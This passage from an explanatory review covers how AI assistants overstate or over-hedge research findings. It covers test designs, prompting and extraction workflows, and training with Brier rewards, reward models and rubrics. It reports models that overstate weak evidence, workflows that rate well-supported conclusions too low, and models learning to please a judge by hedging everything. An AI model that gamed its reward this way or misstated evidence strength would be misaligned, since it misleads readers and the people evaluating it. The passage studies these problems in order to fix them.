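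| Version of the paper | Repeats the authors | Follows the evidence | Hedges everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 students, cautious abstract | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 40 students, confident abstract | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 4,000 students, cautious abstract | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 4,000 students, confident abstract | 8 | 8 | 3 |

The average score for the large study minus the average for the small one is 0 for the first model, 5 for the second and 0 for the third. The test therefore detects both a model that hedges everything and one that repeats whatever it reads. If a summary reports the paper's claim and the appraisal separately, only the appraisal should count toward this score, because the reported claim should match the abstract.

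Raters should not know which version a summary came from. If they see "40 students", they may rate the conclusion as weak regardless of its wording, so the researchers should blank out such details before the rating. The researchers can separately record whether the summary included the sample size, the interval and the replication record.

A change in the right direction may still be too small. With the prior used earlier, in which true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3, the best estimate of the app's benefit is 3.3 points for the study with 40 students and 6.9 points for the one with 4,000. Researchers could ask the model to estimate the benefit from each study and compare its answers with these figures. Since the best estimate depends on the prior, they should accept a range of answers.

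The test also needs controls. A model's wording varies from one attempt to the next, so the researchers should have it summarize each version several times. They should also change an irrelevant detail, such as the university's name. If that changes the summary's conclusion as much as removing 3,960 students does, the model isn't responding to the evidence. Invented studies are safer than famous ones, because the model's training data may include whether a famous finding replicated.

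Pairing reduces the number of papers needed because it removes much of the variation between topics. Suppose a one-point change in strength is worth detecting and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 2 points. For 80% power, the test needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 1², or about 32 pairs. If the strong and weak studies were unrelated and their scores had a standard deviation of 2.5, the test would need about 98 studies in each group. Detecting a half-point change would take 126 pairs. Each pair should be about a different study, because summarizing the app paper 126 times would show only how the model handles that one paper.

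## Which prompts, workflows and training methods help?

A useful fix would make an assistant more cautious about the app study with 40 students without making it equally cautious about one with 4,000. Users and companies that build on a model can try better prompts and workflows, while changes to training are mostly up to the model's developer.

### Full documents and specific instructions

GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 opened few of the pages they cited. To test whether reading more would help, Singha Roy and colleagues had both models answer 61 of the ResearcherBench questions again, without web search but with the full text of every document their first report had cited.

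The researchers also tested a set of instructions, both with web search and with the full documents. The models had to state the conditions under which a result was shown, report disagreements between sources, and say when the sources did not support a conclusion. They also had to avoid conclusive language unless the sources clearly justified it, and could not combine separate findings into a stronger conclusion than the sources establish. The table shows the share of main claims that were materially overstated.

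| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

For both models, the two changes together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. A likely reason is that a model can't state a study's conditions if it has seen only a search excerpt that omits them. The instructions are also much more specific than "do not introduce any inaccuracies", the prompt that made most models worse in 2025.

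The experiment can't show whether the models became too cautious, because SmoothScore penalizes only overstatement. A report that hedged every claim could get a perfect score. There are some signs that the models didn't become too cautious. With both changes, the reports were 30% to 40% longer than the originals and contained only about a tenth fewer main claims. In one example, about training medical AI without pooling patient data, the agent recommended much the same combination of safeguards as before but added that the documents did not show it would remove every technical and legal barrier. But the researchers picked this example by hand.

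The models also revised their original reports, and the revisions were scored against expert-written rubrics for overall quality. Revising with the cited documents raised the score by 4.1 points for Luna and 9.7 for Sonnet 5, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 without them. Access to the documents therefore seems to make reports more useful as well as less overstated.

Adding related material may help much less than supplying the source itself. Williams had models summarize clinical trials with extra evidence from PubMed, a database of medical papers. The average entailment score, which estimates how well the source supports a summary, rose by only 0.0125. With 1,800 summaries, even this increase was statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

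Other prompt experiments don't measure overstatement. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, found that repeating key sentences from an abstract in the prompt made summaries share more words with it. Repeating random sentences had a similar effect. The pilot used only eight abstracts, and matching an overconfident abstract more closely would not be an improvement.

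### Asking about spin first

Yun and colleagues tested several prompts to reduce the effect of spin on models' benefit ratings. With the original prompt, the effect was 3.38 points. Telling the model whether the abstract contained spin reduced it to 1.94 points, or to 2.59 when the label came from the model's own earlier answer, which was often wrong. Asking the model to look for spin first and then rate the benefit in the same answer reduced the effect most, to 1.14 points.

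The prompts were less effective on the 150 abstracts from other fields, where the original difference was 1.99 points. Correct labels reduced it to 1.05, but the models' own labels left it at 2.00. Having the models look for spin first helped somewhat, though less than with the cancer trials. All the models were from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

A smaller difference between ratings of abstracts with and without spin doesn't prove that a prompt works. In a trial of a cervical examination, for example, the abstract with spin emphasized a benefit in women with mildly abnormal test results, while the rewritten version reported no significant benefit overall. GPT-4o mini originally rated the benefit at 7 with spin and 3 without. When it looked for spin first, both ratings fell, to 4 with spin and 2 without.

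That may be reasonable for a trial with a nonsignificant result, which all 30 cancer trials had. Yun and colleagues did not test trials that clearly showed a benefit, so the prompt could make models discount strong trials as well. This should be checked before anyone adopts the prompt for general use.

### Extracting the facts before writing

An assistant can also summarize a study in two steps. It first fills in a form with the sample size, effect, confidence interval, design and other essential facts, along with the passage that supports each one. It then writes the summary from the form. An empty field would prompt it to write "the abstract does not give a confidence interval" instead of leaving the interval out.

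Ordinary software can check the form. For the app study, two groups of 20 with a standard deviation of 10 should give an interval that extends about 6.2 points on either side of the estimate. If the form contained an interval from 5 to 9 points, the software would flag it, because an interval that narrow would require about 192 students per group. The model may have copied the interval from a different analysis.

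Models are good at finding the sample size. *Beyond human gold standards* tested this on 1,020 abstracts. The small open model Qwen 2.5 7B extracted the number of randomized participants correctly in 93% to 96% of cases, depending on its settings. When an abstract gave only the size of each group, so that the reader had to add the numbers, accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for individual human reviewers and by 3 to 6 points for individual models. When at least three models agreed that an abstract gave no sample size, they were right more than 90% of the time.

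Extracting an effect correctly is harder, because the model has to match the number to the right outcome, groups and analysis. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL on 52 papers from five fields. The average F1 score was 0.70 for sample size but 0.00 for complete records containing the variables, statistical method, conditions and effect size. The models swapped the cause and the outcome in 15.5% of their incorrect variable pairs. They also attached results to the wrong analysis, particularly when a paper used the same variables several times.

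The F1 score of zero probably understates how well the models can do. The paper also reports that they recovered 45% of the complete records from papers with five or fewer results, which is hard to reconcile with that score. Many of the papers contained dozens of results, and the models had to extract all of them, whereas a summary usually needs one or two. The models did better on average when they read one paper at a time, so an assistant comparing several studies should fill in a separate form for each.

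In tests on medical papers, accuracy also depended on the type of information being extracted. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested models from 2024 on sepsis trials. The models extracted background details without errors in 82% to 92% of cases, but ChatGPT-4o did so for clinical outcomes in only 64%, and changing the prompt helped little. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, found higher scores, between 89% and 92%, for ChatGPT and the research assistant Elicit. But 4% of the extracted data were made up, and they recommend pairing an AI tool with a human extractor.

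A data extraction tool can have high overall accuracy without being tested on the numbers that matter. *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"* (Challener and O'Horo, 2026) criticizes a study that reported 100% accuracy for a tool based on OpenAI's o3. The study tested fields such as a paper's time, place and theme, but no effect estimates or denominators.

A model may also be unable to read some of the information it needs. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes an automated system for systematic reviews that checks whether extracted values are plausible and consistent. It can't reliably read figures, supplementary files or complicated tables, which often contain details about harms and secondary outcomes. The system also records the model's confidence rating for each value, but uses these ratings only to prioritize human checks, because nobody has calibrated them.

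A form helps the model include the sample size and interval, but the model still has to decide how strong a conclusion they justify. A second model could check the draft for overstatement. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find the evidence for a claim in the body of a paper and score how far the claim goes beyond it. The work used more than 10,000 sets of claims and evidence from machine-learning papers, so the model might need retraining for medicine or psychology. Like SmoothScore, a check for overstatement alone would miss a summary that is too cautious.

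### When a workflow doubts almost everything

Workflows that rate evidence can be too cautious. *CalBrief* (Fu, Kang and Zhao, 2026) collected 96 conclusions from 16 groups of AI papers. People judged 61 of the conclusions to be moderately supported and 35 to be weakly supported. A model then extracted the role of each paper and any gaps in the evidence, and fixed rules turned this information into a rating. The rules rated 59 of the 61 moderately supported conclusions too low and the other two correctly.

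The main mistake was to treat a limited claim as an uncertain one. If the available papers tested a method on only one benchmark, the rules lowered the rating for lack of tests elsewhere, even when the conclusion was only about that benchmark. In a study of 4,000 students, the same mistake would be to call "the app raised students' scores on this test" uncertain because the researchers had not tested older adults. The lack of older participants is a reason to limit the claim to students, but it doesn't make that claim less certain.

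Fu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash to rate the conclusions directly. The models did much worse when they could choose "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence" as well as "moderate" or "weak". Part of this drop came from the scoring, which counted the new answers as wrong because the human ratings used only "moderate" and "weak". When the researchers converted "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" to "weak", Claude did better than with the original two choices, but the other two models did not. The extra labels may be useful, but a developer should test how often a model uses them on strong evidence.

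### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Training can discourage both too much confidence and too little. Suppose a model reads about a finding and states a probability p that it will replicate. Researchers then repeat the study, and the outcome is 1 if the finding replicates and 0 if it doesn't. The model receives the Brier reward:

reward = 1 – (p – outcome)².

If the finding has a 25% chance of replicating and the model states 90%, it earns 0.99 a quarter of the time and 0.19 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.39. If it states 25%, it earns 0.81 on average. More generally, when the true chance is q, the average reward is

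1 – q(1 – q) – (p – q)².

The model can change only the last term, which is zero when p equals q. This makes the scoring rule strictly proper, meaning that stating the true probability always earns the highest average score. Many simple rules don't have this property. If the reward were one minus the distance between p and the outcome, and the true probability were 25%, stating 25% would earn 0.625 on average and stating 0% would earn 0.75, so training would push the model to dismiss the finding completely.

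The Brier reward also penalizes hedging on a strong finding. If a finding has a 90% chance of replicating, a model that states 90% receives an average reward of 0.91, while one that hedges by stating 50% receives 0.75.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. If half of all findings replicate, a model that always gives a 50% chance of replication is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish strong findings from weak ones. Researchers call this ability discrimination and often measure it with the AUC.

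### Training on 96,000 biological hypotheses

Igoe and colleagues used the Brier reward to train a model on EDB-Bio, the collection of biological hypotheses where they found that models overreact to single results. The training set, released in October 2026, has 96,000 hypotheses, divided equally among three areas: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are linked to human traits.

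Before any such training, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol changed their probabilities too much after each new result, and their probabilities were too low on average. These low estimates may have been partly reasonable, because Igoe and colleagues had made half of the hypotheses true, while the original data were less balanced. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made them worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

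The researchers trained several versions of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B and called them Ibis0. The version with the best overall forecasts used a separate numerical output and a different proper scoring rule. It had a Brier score of 0.177, compared with 0.25 for always stating 50%. Its AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.75 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.74 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The versions that wrote their probabilities as text were better calibrated, with an average error of about 3 percentage points instead of 7. Training also nearly eliminated overreaction to single results in the version that answered without reasoning first. Its β, which is 1 when changes in probability are the right size, rose from 0.13 to 0.89.

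After this training, the average probability the model gave to hypotheses rose toward the true rate of 50%, and the model distinguished true hypotheses from false ones more clearly, so the training didn't work by making the model doubt everything.

Igoe and colleagues also trained the version with numerical output on two of the areas and tested it on the third. Calibration carried over to the new area, but discrimination did not. The model still used a sensible range of probabilities but lacked the information needed to assign the higher ones to the likelier hypotheses. Depending on the area, it kept 26% to 70% of the benefit of training on all three.

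A model trained on biology might therefore give reasonable probabilities for psychology findings on average without being able to tell which ones will replicate. Even the calibration may not carry over, because exactly half of the hypotheses were true in every area. A model trained on that balance would probably be overconfident in a field where only one finding in ten holds up. Training on replications would avoid some of these problems, but FLoRA has only about 2,100 pairs of studies, compared with 96,000 hypotheses.

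A method that needs no retraining came close to Ibis0 on calibration. The researchers used known outcomes to fit a curve that corrects a model's existing probabilities. This can't improve discrimination, because a finding that the model ranked too low stays too low.

### From calibrated numbers to calibrated prose

A model that has learned to state good probabilities won't necessarily use them in other tasks. When asked which experiment to run next, Ibis0 did no better than other models. It beat them only when software used its probabilities to calculate how much each experiment would reveal. A model could likewise give a memory app a 25% chance of working and still write "the app improves memory".

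Giving models the right numbers may not be enough, since it did not help them describe the certainty of the simulated forecasts by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues. Software could choose the phrase instead, for example by converting every probability between 20% and 40% to "probably not". The wording would then be consistent, but readers would still interpret it differently.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a finished answer so that its wording matches a confidence estimate. The method represents the confidence a phrase conveys as a range of probabilities rather than a single number. It gave better-calibrated answers than prompting alone, but the confidence expressed in the rewritten answer can only be as accurate as the original estimate.

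Another approach is to train a model to hedge as it writes. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) splits the model's own answers into separate claims, estimates the model's confidence in each one, and adds phrases to the answers that express that confidence. The model then trains on the edited answers. The method aims to change how the model expresses its claims but not which claims it makes. According to Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, it improves the calibration of hedges.

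*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports similar success with Qwen3-8B. After fine-tuning, the model's hedges were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On one set of factual questions, the hedges were more informative than strong alternatives such as asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

These methods should leave well-supported claims alone, because they add strong hedges only where confidence is low. But they measure the model's confidence in its answer, often by checking whether it gives the same answer several times. An assistant that summarizes the app study's abstract might write "the app improves memory" every time, because the abstract states that conclusion. Training on this measure would teach it to leave out the hedge. For research summaries, the confidence estimate has to reflect the strength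 of the evidence, measured, for example, by a forecast of whether the finding will replicate or by an expert's certainty rating.

### Changing what the reward model prefers

If preference training makes models overconfident, developers can try to correct the reward model. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* found that reward models favour answers with high confidence scores attached, and proposed reward calibration as a remedy. One version trains the reward model on answers with confidence scores, so that it learns to prefer high confidence for good answers and low confidence for bad ones.

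This remedy concerns confidence in an answer, but developers could adapt it to research summaries. They would show the reward model two summaries of the same study that differ only in how firmly they state the conclusion. The cautious summary should score higher for the study with 40 students, and the firm one should score higher for an otherwise identical study with 4,000. If the developers included only weak studies, the reward model could learn to always prefer caution, and the language model would then hedge strong findings too.

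### Using a rubric as the reward

A rubric can reward several parts of a good summary separately. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important and optional ones, plus "pitfalls" for common mistakes. For summaries of single studies, a simple rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the number of participants | +5 |
| Shows how small or large the true effect could be | +5 |
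| Names the main weakness of the design | +3 |
| States a weakly supported effect as fact | –8 |
| Casts doubt on a well-supported effect | –8 |

Under this rubric, "The app, tested on 40 students (95% CI 0.8 to 13.2), is proven to boost memory" gets 2 points. The careful one-sentence summary recommended earlier gets 10, since it omits only the design weakness. During training, the model writes several summaries of the same paper, and a judge model scores them. In a common method, each summary's reward is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the group contained only these two summaries, the careful one would get +1 and the other –1, and the model would become more likely to write like the careful one.

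Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, used rubrics to train the small open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on medical conversations. A language model wrote a rubric for each conversation, guided by examples from medical experts. The table shows the model's scores on HealthBench-Hard, OpenAI's set of 1,000 difficult medical conversations, before and after training on about 28,000 dialogues.

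| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 7.0 | 37.3 |
| Hedging | 12.2 | 43.8 |
| Accuracy | 24.1 | 38.1 |
| Completeness | 0.8 | 48.9 |
| Communication quality | 57.5 | 42.1 |

The hedging score measures how well answers meet the criteria for conversations that involve uncertainty, not how many hedges they contain. Its rise is encouraging, but it doesn't show separately whether the model became too cautious when the evidence was strong. The fall in communication quality suggests that a model that earns points for every item it includes may write answers that are complete but hard to read. A research summary with a long list of limitations could have the same problem.

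Training also depends on a judge that may give different verdicts on the same answer. *RAR^2* (2026) describes a method that asks the judge about each criterion several times and drops the criteria with unreliable verdicts. It outperformed other ways of training with rubrics on three benchmarks. However, a judge can easily be consistent about whether a research summary gives the number of participants, but may be inconsistent about whether the conclusion is too strong. Dropping the second criterion would leave a rubric that rewards a model for copying the right numbers next to an exaggerated claim.

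Models can also learn to please the judge by hedging everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, counters this by reducing the reward when a caption contains too many phrases such as "hard to tell". The reward R becomes

R × exp(–c × max(0, n – n_free)),

where n is the number of such phrases, n_free is the number allowed without penalty, and c sets the strength of the penalty. If c were 0.1 and a caption contained six vague phrases when two were allowed, it would keep 67% of its reward.

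The method allows more vague phrases in longer captions. For research summaries, the number allowed should depend on the strength of the evidence instead. A summary of the study with 40 students needs to express doubt about the size of the benefit, but the same words in a summary of the study with 4,000 should reduce the model's reward.
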